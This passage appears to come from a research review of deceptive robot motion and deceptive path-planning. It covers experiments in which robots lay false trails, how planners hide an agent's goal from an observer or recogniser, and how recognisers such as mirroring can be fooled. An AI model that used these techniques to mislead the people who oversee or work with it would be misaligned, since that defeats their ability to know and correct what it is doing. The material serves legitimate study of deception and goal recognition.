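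Jian and colleagues concluded that deceptive intent shows in a person's path. This held for the drawings in their study, where the normal routes were nearly straight and the deceptive ones were not. The surveillance system was imaginary, though, so the study did not test whether any of the paths would have hidden the target. Jian and colleagues admit that some looked blatantly suspicious. In a companion study with 33 participants, *Towards deceptive intention* (2006), most people thought it more important not to look suspicious than to be deceitful. They had a point, because a crooked path can hide the target and still make it obvious that the person is hiding something, which a security guard might notice even though a naive observer would not.

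### Robots that fooled other robots

Wagner and Arkin (2011), in *Acting Deceptively*, gave the deceiver an explicit model of its observer. Their robot first decides whether deception is worthwhile, using a table of what each side gains from each combination of actions. Its own gains must depend heavily on what the other side does, and the two sides' interests must conflict. Of 1,000 randomly generated tables, 19.1% met both conditions. The robot then predicts how each false signal it could send would change the gains the observer expects from each action, and picks the signal that comes closest to making the wrong action look best.

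Wagner and Arkin tested this with a game of hide-and-seek between two small wheeled robots. The hider had three hiding places, with coloured markers along the paths to them. The hider usually knocked some markers over on its way, so the fallen ones showed where it had gone. Each robot first drove to every hiding place ten times to learn which markers tended to fall. To deceive the seeker, the hider set off towards one place, knocked over the markers on that path and then turned towards another. The seeker searched the wrong place in 15 of 20 trials.

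That figure is weak evidence that the deception worked. A seeker guessing at random would be wrong two thirds of the time, so it would have about a 30% chance of being wrong in at least 15 of 20 trials. The breakdown of the trials is better evidence. The hider knocked over the wrong markers in seven trials, which included all five failures. In the other 13, it laid the trail it intended, and the seeker followed it every time. A seeker guessing at random would have only about a 0.5% chance of being wrong 13 times in a row.

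The false trail therefore worked, but on a seeker that could not take deception into account. The seeker had learned what the markers meant from its own drives, which involved no deception, so it could not allow for the hider knocking them over on purpose. Wagner and Arkin also deliberately kept it from learning between trials, so that the experiment would not become a contest between learning algorithms. As a result, the trials provide little evidence of how a person would react.

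In a simulated version of the game, the seekers had different combinations of heat, sound and vision sensors, and the hider could leave a false heat signature, noise or set of tracks. Before choosing, the hider could ask the seeker up to three questions about its sensors. Deception succeeded 78% of the time with no questions and 95% with three, which suggests that a deceiver does better if it knows what its observer can perceive. Seekers with no sensors could not be deceived this way, and missed the hider about 66% of the time, as expected by chance.

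In Shim and Arkin's *Biologically-Inspired Deceptive Behavior for a Robot* (2012), the observer also doesn't allow for deception. Tree squirrels patrol the places where they have stored food, but if a rival is nearby they visit empty places too. Shim and Arkin's simulated robot stores items in several caches and visits the fullest most often, staying one second for each item. When it detects a competitor, it patrols empty locations instead. The competitor times the robot's stops and raids the location if a stop lasts longer than a fixed threshold.

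Shim and Arkin measured how long the competitor took to find and raid a real cache in 30 simulated runs with the false patrols and 30 without. The false patrols delayed the discovery, according to Shim's project page, *Bio-inspired Robot Deception*. A longer paper, *Robot Deception and Squirrel Behavior* (2014), added experiments with real robots. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Learn Deceptive Behaviors from Squirrels*, the false patrols work because the competitor relies only on the fact that squirrel robots tend to visit caches. But the experimenters wrote both the patrol behavior and the rule it exploits, so the delay does not show how long the patrols would protect the food from a competitor that learned from raiding an empty cache.

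### Legible motion turned round

The first model of the observer that researchers tested on large numbers of people came from work on robots that need to make their intentions clear. Dragan's thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), concerns such robots in workspaces they share with people. It distinguishes two properties of motion that roboticists had often confused. *Predictable* motion is what an observer would expect if she already knew the goal. *Legible* motion lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. If two bottles stand side by side on a table, a straight reach for the right-hand one is predictable, but a reach that swings out to the right is more legible because it rules out the other bottle sooner. This exaggeration emerged when the robot chose its motion to maximise legibility, without Dragan programming it in.

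Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014), in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, reversed the aim, and a longer version called *Deceptive robot motion* (2015) added a study of repeated deception. Their observer expects the robot to move efficiently. Suppose the robot has moved from its start S to its current position Q. The probability the observer gives to each goal G is

P(G | motion from S to Q) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

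C(S→Q) is the cost of the motion so far, and V_G is the optimal cost of reaching G from a given position. The fraction compares the cost of reaching G by way of the observed motion with the cost of going there directly, so detours are again evidence against a goal.

The cost of the motion so far is the same for every goal and cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. That leaves V_G(S) − V_G(Q) in the exponent, which is Masters and Sardina's 2017 cost difference with the sign reversed. This observer therefore also ignores the robot's route. But the formula takes the exponential of the cost difference without the logistic function that made Masters and Sardina's probabilities flat on long paths. At (2,6) on the grid in the running example, with path length as the cost, it gives the real goal a probability of 0.018 and the decoy goal 0.982.

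A legible robot chooses the path that keeps the probability of its real goal as high as possible throughout the motion. A deceptive robot uses the same formula and keeps that probability as low as possible. Writing ξ for a path, it solves

minimise over ξ: ∫ P(real goal | ξ up to time t) dt

### Three strategies

Before settling on what the robot should do, Dragan and colleagues asked six novices and a senior animation designer to draw deceptive paths for a disc on a screen, in 11 layouts with two or three possible goals. When asked for the robot's normal path, every novice drew a straight line. Their deceptive paths for the two-goal layouts fell into a few groups:

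- In 67% of cases the path exaggerated towards the other goal. Most of these paths went round the far side of that goal before turning to the real one, and many circled it first, as if hovering.
- In 14% the path switched back and forth, suggesting one goal and then the other.
- In 7% the path went plainly to the other goal and then on to the real one.
- In about 5% the path stayed ambiguous for as long as possible.

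In Bell and Whaley's vocabulary, Dragan and colleagues class exaggeration as decoying, switching as dazzling and ambiguity as masking. They gave each of the three its own objective:

exaggerating: maximise ∫ P(decoy goal | ξ up to t) dt
switching: maximise ∫ P(σ(t) | ξ up to t) dt
ambiguous: minimise ∫ |P(real goal | ξ up to t) − P(other goal | ξ up to t)| dt

In the switching objective, σ(t) specifies which goal the motion should suggest at each moment. Dragan and colleagues set it to the decoy goal for the first and third quarters of the motion and the real goal for the second and fourth. With only two goals, exaggerating is the same as minimising the probability of the real goal, because the two goals' probabilities add up to one.

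In the running grid example, the best path depends on the objective. The table gives averages over all the cells the agent enters, with path length as the cost.

| Path | Moves | Average probability of the real goal | Average gap between the two goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right, then up) | 10 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| B (up, then right) | 10 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| C (by way of the decoy goal) | 18 | 0.26 | 0.90 |

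As expected, path C is the most deceptive of the three if the aim is to make the observer guess wrong. Path B is best if the aim is to keep her unsure, and it takes no more moves than path A. Neither objective penalizes the eight extra moves on path C.

A robot arm has no short list of paths to compare, so Dragan and colleagues used functional gradient descent, which improves a whole path a little at a time. The program represents the path as a fixed number of positions equally spaced in time and starts with the predictable one. At each step it works out how small changes to the path would change the objective U, and moves the path in the direction that improves it:

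new ξ = ξ − (1/η) · A⁻¹ · ∇U(ξ)

Here ∇U(ξ) is the gradient of the objective and η limits the step size. The matrix A defines the distance between two paths and spreads a change at one point across the rest of the path, which keeps the motion smooth. Another term keeps the robot away from obstacles. The program uses the squared speed, summed over the motion, as the cost C. Planning took less than a second for an arm with seven joints.

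### Tests on people

The next study compared the program's exaggerated path with a straight line, the animator's path and a hovering path drawn by one of the novices. Dragan and colleagues recruited 240 people online and kept the 234 who passed a control question. Each person watched only one video, so nobody could learn from an earlier one. The video showed the disc following one of the paths to an early, middle or late point, and the person then guessed the goal and rated their confidence.

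All three deceptive paths misled significantly more people than the straight line. The program's path revealed the goal earliest, and 65% of its viewers guessed correctly by the late point. The novice's hovering path fooled people for longer than the professional animator's. Dragan and colleagues concluded that the program performs about as well as the animator, but their equivalence test gave p = 0.07, just short of the usual standard.

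Another 313 people judged the program's three strategies from clips that stopped at six different points. As the observer model had predicted, exaggeration deceived the most people, followed by ambiguity and then switching, and all the differences were significant. However, the ambiguous path deceived more people than the model predicted. Many viewers were unsure, as intended, but a surprising number said the disc was clearly heading for one goal or the other when it was moving straight up the middle. For them, a path meant to cause ignorance could create a false belief instead. Subjects in Schmidt and colleagues' experiments in the 1970s had also settled on a single explanation when several fitted. The model didn't capture this habit because it divided belief evenly between the goals.

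The same method worked on a real robot arm that reached for one of two bottles. In videos shown to 120 people, its deceptive reach misled significantly more viewers than a direct one. Those it fooled reasoned much as the formula assumes, and one wrote that the first movement would have been inefficient if the robot had been reaching for the other bottle. When the arm changed direction, some kept their first guess and suggested that it was adjusting its angle to grasp that bottle. A formula based only on the arm's current position cannot capture this, because their belief depended on how they had interpreted the earlier movement.

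Six people then tried to make deceptive arm movements while a motion-capture system recorded them. Three exaggerated their movement towards the wrong object, much as the robot did. One moved towards it in the ordinary way because they thought an exaggerated movement would make an opponent in a game suspicious. Later researchers compared their own methods with the robot's in further user studies.

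### Trust and repeated deception

Dragan and colleagues also studied how people feel about a robot that has tricked them. Twelve people played a game in which they had to guess which of two bottles the robot was reaching for and grab it first. The robot moved predictably in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Seven players thought the robot had deceived them on purpose. Of the other five, two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand, and three attributed it to the way the arm worked.

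After the third round, the players rated the robot as a better adversary and trusted it less. Both changes remained significant after a correction for testing several ratings at once. The players also rated the robot as more engaging and more intelligent, but the first change was not significant after the correction and the second was not significant even before it (p = 0.11). The paper's discussion nevertheless lists both among the significant effects. Because no comparison group played a third round against an honest robot, the drop in trust could have come partly or entirely from losing rather than from being deceived.

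In the last study, the robot deceived the same people six times. Dragan and colleagues expected exaggeration to stop working, because if the robot always suggests the wrong one of two goals, people can infer that its real goal is the other. They modelled this as a game in which the robot either suggests the decoy goal or moves legibly towards the real one, and the person either trusts the suggestion or assumes the opposite. The robot gains a point if the person is wrong and loses one if the person is right. If it lied more than half the time, a person could win on average by always distrusting it, and if it lied less than half the time, by always trusting it. The robot's best strategy is therefore to lie at random half the time.

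The study divided 51 people among three strategies: always exaggerating, always ambiguous, and a mixture that exaggerated in the first round and then followed the random rule. In each round, people guessed the goal halfway through the motion and then saw where the robot went. Exaggeration fooled everyone in the first round, while ambiguity fooled about 40%. By the sixth round, ambiguity was significantly more deceptive than exaggeration. The mixture was the most deceptive over all six rounds, because people who had seen the robot move honestly kept believing it.

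The mixture's advantage may not last. The random rule governed five rounds and happened to produce three lies and two honest rounds, which favoured the robot as long as people trusted it. Dragan and colleagues expected the mixture and the ambiguous strategy to become indistinguishable over many more rounds, with people wrong about half the time under either. Exaggeration and ambiguity did not differ significantly over all six rounds, but with about 17 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference.

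Later work addressed two limits of this method. First, gradient descent is local, so it stops at a path that no small change would improve, even if a very different path would be far more deceptive. If a building stands in the robot's way, for instance, a search that starts with a path round the left side may never find a better one round the right. Second, the emphasis on smoothness discourages sharp turns like those in the animator's path, and the program never produced anything like the novice's hovering.

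The second limit is that the model's observer has the same expectations in the sixth round as in the first, whereas the people in the study had changed theirs by then. Dragan and colleagues worked around this by calculating separately how often the robot should lie, but the formula that shaped each movement still assumed an observer who had never seen the robot before.

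## Deceptive path-planning, 2017–2020

A planner that works on a graph can search the whole map, unlike Dragan and colleagues' local search, but it needs an exact test of which paths are deceptive. Masters and Sardina proposed such a test in 2017. They use the cost-difference recogniser as the observer, and the planner can use its heat map to label every node as deceptive or truthful before the agent moves.

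### Truthful and deceptive steps

The observer prefers goals with lower cost differences, so a node n is *truthful* if

optc(n, gᵣ) − optc(s, gᵣ) < optc(n, g) − optc(s, g)

for every other candidate g, and deceptive otherwise. On the running grid, both goals are 10 moves from the start, so those terms cancel and a node is truthful if it is nearer to the real goal than to the decoy. That makes columns 5 to 8 truthful. In columns 0 to 3 the decoy ranks first, and in column 4 the two goals tie, so all of these are deceptive.

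Masters and Sardina describe how deceptive a path is by its magnitude, density and extent. *Magnitude* is the strength of the deception at a single step. For simulation, it is the lead of the strongest decoy over the real goal:

simulation(n) = max P(g | n) − P(gᵣ | n), over all g other than gᵣ

For dissimulation, it is the observer's uncertainty, which they measure with Shannon's entropy. The standard form is

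H(n) = −Σ P(g | n) · log₂ P(g | n)

summed over all the candidate goals. Entropy is zero if the observer is certain and highest if all the candidates are equally likely, when it reaches 1 bit for two goals and 2.32 bits for five. Masters and Sardina's paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which turns the scale upside down. If a planner took the printed version literally and looked for the highest total among the 210 shortest paths on the grid, it would choose path A, which gives the goal away soonest.

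Magnitude also depends on the formula the recogniser uses. At (2,6), adding the constant of 100 raises the simulation score from about 0.01 to 0.96. Masters and Sardina left magnitude for later work and judged paths by density and extent, which depend only on which goal ranks first.

*Density* is one divided by the number of truthful nodes on the path, regardless of how many nodes the path has in total. Path B has 11 nodes and path C has 19, but each has four truthful nodes, so both have a density of 1/4.

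### The last deceptive point

With equal priors, all candidate goals are equally likely at the start, so every path begins with a deceptive step. Every path ends with a truthful step, because the observer sees the agent stop. The *last deceptive point* is the deceptive node after which all remaining nodes are truthful, so the observer identifies the goal correctly at each of them.

Masters and Sardina call a path strongly deceptive if every node up to its last deceptive point is deceptive, and weakly deceptive if the observer identifies the goal for a while and then loses track of it again. These terms can be misleading, because Path A counts as strongly deceptive even though its last deceptive point is the start. The observer had no earlier chance to identify the goal.

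A planner should put the last deceptive point as late as possible, but "late" is hard to define for paths of different lengths. Masters and Sardina compare two paths to the same goal. One has its last deceptive point at step 312, with 200 steps left, and the other at step 203, with 10 left. Counting steps from the start favours the first path, even though its agent's goal is exposed for the last 200 steps. It also favours pointless loops, since an agent can postpone its last deceptive point by circling a decoy without getting any nearer to its goal. *Worst-case distinctiveness*, a measure of how long an environment lets agents act without revealing their goals, also counts steps, and its designers had to cap the length of the paths they considered.

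Masters and Sardina instead measure how much of the necessary journey the agent has completed:

path completion at n = optc(s, gᵣ) − optc(n, gᵣ)

They compare this to a project plan, in which progress depends on how much work is left, however much effort has gone into wrong turns. On path C, the agent has a path completion of −4 when it reaches the bottom-left corner, because it is now 14 moves from the real goal, up from 10 at the start. When it reaches the decoy goal, it has made ten moves and its path completion is 2.

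The *extent* of a deception is the path completion at the last deceptive point. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) instead uses the distance left to travel from that point, which ranks the paths to a given goal in the same order. The table adds path D, which goes right 1, up 3, left 1, up 3 and right 4.

| Path | Cost | Last deceptive point | Extent | Truthful nodes | Density |
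|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | (4,0), the start | 0 | 10 | 1/10 |
| B | 10 | (4,6) | 6 | 4 | 1/4 |
| C | 18 | (4,6) | 6 | 4 | 1/4 |
| D | 12 | (4,6) | 6 | 8 | 1/8 |

Path D is weakly deceptive because it reveals the goal in column 5 and then hides it again. Paths B and C have the same extent and density, but C takes 8 more moves. C's extra moves make the observer prefer the decoy for most of the journey, while B only keeps her undecided. Of the three measures, only magnitude reflects this difference.

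### How close the agent can get

No path on this grid has an extent above 6. Around each goal is an area where that goal is always the most likely one, and the agent has to cross this area to reach the goal. Masters and Sardina call the size of this area the *radius of maximum probability*. They estimate it from three optimal path costs: *a* from the start to the real goal, *b* from the start to the decoy, and *c* between the two goals.

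Imagine an agent walking along an optimal path from the decoy to the real goal. At some point the observer's preference switches from one to the other. If that point is at distance r from the real goal, it is at distance c − r from the decoy, and the two cost differences are equal there:

r − a = (c − r) − b

r = (c + a − b) / 2

With several decoys, the planner calculates r for each one and takes the smallest. The 2017 paper's formula takes the minimum over all the candidates, including the real goal, for which r is always zero. Masters and Sardina (2019) left the real goal out in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, as they must have intended to do in 2017.

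On the running example's grid, a and b are both 10 and c is 8, so r is 4. The greatest possible path completion at the last deceptive point is a − r, or 6.

This derivation considers only the path between the two goals, but a short proof covers every other path. Take any node n at a distance x from the real goal, with x less than r. Travelling from the real goal to the decoy costs at least c by any route, including one through n, so n must be at least c − x from the decoy. The decoy's cost difference is then at least c − x − b, and the real goal's is x − a. Subtracting the real goal's figure from the decoy's gives at least

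(c − x − b) − (x − a) = 2(r − x)

which is positive. The observer therefore rates the real goal above the decoy at n, whichever way the agent came. The same argument applies to every other decoy, because r is the smallest of their radii. Every node closer than r is truthful, so no path can have its last deceptive point there.

The proof assumes that a journey costs the same in both directions. That is true on the grid and in the open spaces that the 2019 paper covers, but the 2017 definition of a map also allows one-way streets, and the guarantee can fail on maps that have them.

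How long an agent can deceive thus depends on the layout as well as its route. Suppose the convoy's real destination is a village on the shortest road to a city that is another candidate. Then b equals a + c, the radius for that decoy is zero, and the observer cannot rule out the city until the convoy stops. If the city is instead on the shortest road to the village, a equals b + c and the radius for that decoy is the whole distance between them. With no other candidates, the observer identifies the village as soon as the convoy passes the city.

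On a discrete map, the formula gives only a lower bound, because there may be no node at the tipping point. Suppose a, b and c are 10, 10 and 8 kilometres, so the formula gives 4 kilometres, but the only junctions on the road between the goals are 3 and 6 kilometres from the real one. At the 3-kilometre junction, the real goal already looks more likely, so the closest junction on that road where the agent can still deceive is the one at 6 kilometres. The true radius is 6 kilometres if no other road has a closer junction where deception is possible. The formula is exact on a four-connected grid where every move has length 1, because a + b + c is always even there, which makes r a whole number.

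Guards can also use the radius. With five candidate goals, Masters and Sardina's method takes nine ordinary path searches to find the radius for one goal. Within it, guards can be sure of the agent's most likely destination without calculating any probabilities. Outside it, they can't work out the most likely destination from the radius alone. For example, the corner (8,0) on the running example's grid is six moves from the real goal, which is beyond the radius, but it is still truthful.

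### Deception at no extra cost

Path B reaches the greatest possible extent in ten moves, the same number as any honest shortest path. Masters and Sardina stress that this contradicts the usual picture of a deceptive path as full of loops and detours. They argue that a fully deceptive path can also be fully rational.

Their formula limits what such a path can achieve, though. The optimal cost from the start to a goal g cannot exceed the cost of going there by way of n. So g's cost difference at n is never lower than −optc(s, n), with equality only if n lies on an optimal path to g. An agent that keeps to an optimal path to its real goal therefore gives that goal the lowest possible cost difference at every step. With equal priors, the real goal always ranks first, alone or tied.

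A shortest path can therefore keep this observer unsure, but it can never make her prefer a decoy. On the grid, the agent would have to step into column 3 to make her prefer one, which adds at least two moves. Under Price and colleagues' stricter definition, path B is not deceptive.

### Four ways to plan a path

Masters and Sardina's planning strategies all use a *target node*, a deceptive node as close as possible to the edge of the radius. The planner finds it on an optimal path between the real goal and whichever decoy gives the smallest r. If no node lies exactly at r, the planner takes the next one further out. On the running grid, the target node is (4,6). Every strategy's path goes straight from the target node to the real goal, so the strategies differ only in how they reach the target node.

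The simplest strategy goes via the decoy. The agent takes an optimal path to the decoy and then an optimal path from there to the real goal, passing the target node on the way, as in Path C. By the argument about shortest paths, the decoy always ranks first or tied for first while the agent is on an optimal path to it. Between the decoy and the target node, the decoy is still at least as likely as the real goal. Every step up to the target is therefore deceptive on any map where costs are the same in both directions.

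The drawback is that the detour makes the path longer. Masters and Sardina also expected people, unlike the recogniser, to notice the deception as soon as the agent left the decoy.

The direct strategy takes an optimal path from the start to the target node, which is the shortest way to pass through it. This path may include truthful nodes, so it may reveal the goal and then hide it again. On the empty grid, the strategy happens to produce path B. If an obstacle blocks (4,3), however, the agent has to leave column 4 to get round it. Going left or right takes 12 moves in total, so the direct strategy may produce either route, although the left side is deceptive and the right side is truthful.

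The biased strategy modifies A\*, the search method that standard path-planners use. A\* explores the nodes with the lowest sum of the cost so far and an estimate of the cost remaining. If a node appears nearer to the real goal than to the decoy, the biased strategy multiplies its estimate by a constant greater than 1, so the search tends towards the decoy's side of the map. But the nodes nearer to the real goal are the same as the truthful ones only if the start is equally far from both goals. Otherwise, the bias pushes the agent away from some nodes that aren't truthful or fails to push it away from some that are.

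Under the pruning strategy, the planner looks up each node on the heat map, discards it if it is truthful, and finds the lowest-cost path to the target through the remaining nodes. At least one such path always exists on a map without one-way streets, because the route via the decoy uses no truthful nodes before the target. With (4,3) blocked, the path goes round on the left. No path that deceives at every step up to the target costs less.

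### Tests on game maps

Masters and Sardina compared the strategies on 50 problems from two computer-game maps, adding to each problem three candidate goals at random places. They cut each path off at the radius, because every path is truthful from there, and ran Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser at six points along the remaining part. The last six columns show the percentage of paths that were still deceptive at each point.

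| Strategy | Mean cost | Mean planning time | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path (A\*) | 215.9 | 0.208 | 78 | 68 | 40 | 32 | 22 | 12 |
| Via the decoy | 375.2 | 1.378 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Direct to the target | 245.2 | 1.997 | 92 | 88 | 76 | 72 | 62 | 74 |
| Biased | 245.6 | 1.924 | 90 | 90 | 72 | 66 | 68 | 70 |
| Pruning | 248.7 | 1,423.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

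The perfect scores for pruning and for the route via the decoy follow from the way the planner builds the paths, given that the recogniser in the test ranks the goals as the planner expects. The path lengths are more informative. The route via the decoy is 74% longer than the shortest path, and the pruned path is only 15% longer. The pruned path is also just 1.4% longer than going directly to the target, so on these maps full deception adds very little distance once the agent has decided to pass through the target node.

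The direct and biased strategies did much worse. At each checkpoint, between 8% and 38% of their paths were truthful. The share of deceptive paths rose again just before the radius, so some paths gave the goal away and then hid it again. The bias made little difference. The biased strategy did better than the direct one at two checkpoints and worse at the other four.

The paper gives no unit for its planning times, but pruning took about 6,800 times as long as a plain search for the shortest path. Masters and Sardina attribute this to their program, which calculated the probabilities at each node during the search, and point out that a heat map prepared in advance would remove most of the difference. That helps an agent that often works in the same place with the same candidate goals, but one making a single journey across an unfamiliar area still has to do the calculations.

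Even the shortest paths were deceptive in 40% of cases at the halfway point. An agent that isn't trying to hide its goal will often be on an optimal path to several places at once, which leaves the observer unsure but almost never wrong. This is a useful baseline for judging how well a strategy hides a goal, because some of the hiding is due to the layout of the map.

### Planning for magnitude

Masters and Sardina's planner cannot take a limit on path length. If the convoy has fuel for 230 kilometres and the pruned path takes 249, their strategies offer nothing between the pruned path and the shortest one. *Single Real Goal, Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning*, from January 2020, replaced the target node with a search for the most deceptive path within a limit R on total distance. It also criticised Masters and Sardina for building their paths around the real goal and only one decoy.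 That criticism is fair for the target node, but less so for pruning, which checks every candidate.

The method gives every node a magnitude score in advance, then uses integer programming, a standard technique for choosing the best combination of yes-or-no decisions. For each edge k, a variable xₖ is 1 if the agent uses the edge and 0 if it doesn't. The program solves

maximise Σ (1 + magₖ) · cₖ · xₖ, subject to Σ cₖ · xₖ ≤ R

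where cₖ is the length of the edge and magₖ is the score of the node it leads to. Further constraints make the agent leave the start, arrive at the real goal, and enter every other node as often as it leaves it. The score can be simulation, dissimulation or a weighted combination of the two. The paper repeats the entropy formula without its minus sign, though the ambiguous paths it describes suggest that the program itself looked for uncertainty rather than certainty.

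In an example on an 11-by-11 grid, the shortest path cost 8.24, the route via the decoy cost 15.66, and the paths from Masters and Sardina's other three strategies each cost 13.07. With a budget of 13.07, the simulation and combination paths were deceptive at all five checkpoints. The dissimulation path cost 11.07 and began with a loop, and the observer had identified the real goal by the 75% checkpoint. Finding the simulation path took 0.85 seconds, about 13 times as long as pruning.

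A larger test used game maps with two to five candidate goals and measured how well a recogniser identified the real one. It used the F-measure, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning better deception. Pruning was the best of Masters and Sardina's four strategies. Simulation did better than pruning with two goals and about as well with three to five. Dissimulation did worse than pruning with two or three goals but better with four or five. The recogniser's score against dissimulation fell from about 0.8 with two goals to below 0.5 with five, presumably because a path can be ambiguous between more goals. The equally weighted combination beat pruning every time.

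Unlike Masters and Sardina's observer, the recogniser in this test took the agent's earlier movements into account, and this changed the result for the route via the decoy. That route was the most deceptive in the first half of the journey, but after the agent left the decoy, the recogniser switched to the real goal and the route lost its effect faster than any other. Masters and Sardina had predicted that people would react this way. Their perfect score for the route therefore depends on an observer who ignores how the agent reached its current position.

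The integer program also has weaknesses. With the simulation score, 1 + magₖ is never negative, so a longer path never scores worse than a shorter one and nearly always scores better. This rewards using up the distance budget, which helps explain why the program adds loops when the agent has distance to spare. The paper presents these loops as a benefit for agents with ample resources. The constraints as printed also permit loops disconnected from the agent's route, so the score could include points for deceiving the observer in places the agent never visits. Route-planning programs of this kind usually need an extra constraint to prevent disconnected loops.

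### Larger maps

The integer program has one variable for every edge, and its running time grows exponentially with map size. One of the game maps in the next round of tests has 8,895 positions and 66,783 edges. In *Improving the Scalability of the Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning Using Subgoal Graphs*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2020) shrank the problem in two stages.

Their program first shrinks the map by a factor k, merging each k-by-k square into one cell that is passable if at least half of the square is. It plans a deceptive path on this smaller map. Then, on the original map, it builds a sparse graph whose nodes are the corners of obstacles and the places the first path visited, and plans a second deceptive path on that graph. Ordinary shortest paths can connect the nodes along this second path.

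The table shows the simulation score's results on 50 problems with two decoys each. The number of positions is for the map just mentioned, and the other figures are averages. The checkpoints are again percentages of the path before the last deceptive point.

| Map | Positions | Time to score the nodes | Time to plan | Deceptive at 50% | Deceptive at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 8,895 | 9,038 s | 43.1 s | 96% | 86% |
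| k = 2 | 2,350 | 1,112 s | 9.9 s | 92% | 80% |
| k = 4 | 590 | 49.9 s | 12.1 s | 84% | 62% |
| k = 6 | 262 | 9.0 s | 6.9 s | 82% | 58% |
| k = 8 | 151 | 2.9 s | 7.9 s | 70% | 52% |

Most of the time saved is in scoring the nodes, which took two and a half hours on the full-size map and about three seconds on the smallest. Xu and colleagues call the loss of deception admissible. That seems right for k = 2, but at k = 8 almost half the paths had revealed the goal just before the end, when a convoy would most need to hide it. The combination score held up slightly better, falling from 92% to 60% at the same checkpoint, while dissimulation fell from 56% to 30%.

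Even at full size, 14% of the simulation paths were truthful at the 99% checkpoint, where pruning would have produced none by construction. A program that maximises total magnitude can produce a path with a few revealing steps near the end if that makes the deception stronger earlier on. Whether such a path is better depends on when the observer has to act on her belief. If she has to station the assassin an hour ahead, strong deception early in the journey may be enough to protect the VIP, but if she can send him at the last minute, the extent of the deception matters more.

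### One observer, one journey

Masters and Sardina assume a naive, rational observer who watches only one journey. The integer-programming papers keep the same observer, with a fixed recogniser. These assumptions affect some paths more than others.

An observer who looks only for inefficiency would find path C odd, because it takes 18 moves when 10 would be enough. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) describes a recogniser that checks for this. It compares the agent's behaviour with what a rational agent would do and lowers its confidence in its own ranking when the agent seems irrational, whatever the reason. Path B would not lower its confidence, because every move on it is part of a shortest path to the real goal.

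Repeated journeys are harder to plan for because the heat map is the same each time. The planner would send the convoy by the same deceptive route on Tuesday as on Monday, even if the observer remembered where the convoy had ended up on Monday. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) later studied an observer who learns, in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*.

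## Faster recognition and environments that reveal goals, 2014–2026

Outside path-planning, an observer has no heat map to look up and needs something like Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method, which solves two planning problems for each candidate goal and repeats them after every observed action. With 10 goals and 30 actions, that makes 600 planning problems, and the agent may reach its goal before the observer has solved them.

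Some researchers responded by building recognisers that identify an agent's goal while it is still acting. Others changed the environment so that agents would have to reveal their goals sooner.

### Mirroring

Vered and Kaminka (2017), in *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains*, refined a method called *mirroring*, which they had published with Sivan Biham the year before. For each goal g, it compares the cheapest plan overall with the cheapest plan that includes everything observed so far:

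score(g) = cost of the cheapest plan / cost of the cheapest plan through the observations

A score of 1 means that the agent has made no detour if g is its goal. If all the goals are equally likely at the start, dividing each score by the sum of the scores gives each goal's probability.

Mirroring never requires a plan that avoids the observations, so it is also suitable for robots in continuous space, where no available planner could find a path that avoids some of the observed points while passing through others. The planner finds the optimal plan to each goal once, at the start. After each sighting, it only has to plan from the agent's latest position, because the observed path already covers the rest. The example above would require solving 310 planning problems instead of 600.

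Vered and Kaminka added two shortcuts. In the first, if the newest sighting is closer to the predicted path for the leading goal than to the path for any other goal, the program treats the agent as still heading there and keeps its old plans, minus the part already travelled. In the second, if the agent's latest movement makes an angle of more than 120 degrees with the predicted path to a goal, the program permanently removes that goal. The idea comes from studies in which people preferred to interpret a movement as continuing in a straight line.

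They tested the shortcuts on 220 simulated journeys between points in a three-dimensional space. The last column shows how much of the journey was left when the program settled on the correct goal.

| Version | Planner calls | Planning time | Correct goal ranked first | Journey left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New plans after every sighting | 265 | 105 s | 20% | 22% |
| Skipping unneeded plans | 149 | 50 s | 34% | 25% |
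| Striking off goals | 151 | 75 s | 41% | 42% |
| Both shortcuts | 91 | 36 s | 40% | 42% |
| Plans at the start only | 9 | 7 s | 10% | 7% |

The shortcuts improved accuracy as well as speed, partly because eliminating goals left fewer wrong ones to rank. But the best version still ranked the correct goal first only about 40% of the time. With 19 goals, some deliberately placed close together, the figure for both shortcuts fell to 26%. A robot heading for one of several neighbouring goals is also moving roughly towards the others, so the angle test rarely rules any of them out.

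In another test, a simulated robot on a football field had to work out where its team-mate was going and take up a supporting position. Over 12 combinations of start and goal, it took an average of 8.8 seconds when it knew the goal in advance and 22.6 seconds when it waited for the team-mate to arrive. With mirroring it took 15.7 seconds, halfway between the two.

These tests do not show whether mirroring is more accurate than the 2010 method, which could not run in continuous space, but the running grid example gives some idea of how the two differ. If the agent goes straight to (2,6), mirroring scores the decoy goal 10/10 and the real goal 10/14, so the decoy gets a probability of 0.58. The 2010 formula gives it 0.965. Even when an agent on path A reaches the real goal, mirroring gives that goal a probability of only 0.64, so its ranking of the goals is more useful than its probabilities.

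Mirroring's ranking also depends on the route taken, unlike Masters and Sardina's. Suppose a convoy's candidate goals are a village 5 kilometres away and a city 50 kilometres away, and it drives 10 kilometres in a loop back to its starting point. The cost differences are both zero again. Mirroring scores the village 5/15 and the city 50/60, because the extra 10 kilometres are a smaller share of the longer journey. A convoy bound for the village can therefore make the city look more likely by driving in a loop.

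Removing goals from consideration makes the recogniser easier to deceive. In an open field laid out like the grid, an agent that sets off to the left, as on path C, moves at about 124 degrees to the straight line to the real goal. The program would remove that goal after the first movement and never consider it again. Vered and Kaminka acknowledge that one wrong removal can leave the recogniser with the wrong answer even after it has seen the whole journey.

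### Estimating costs without a planner

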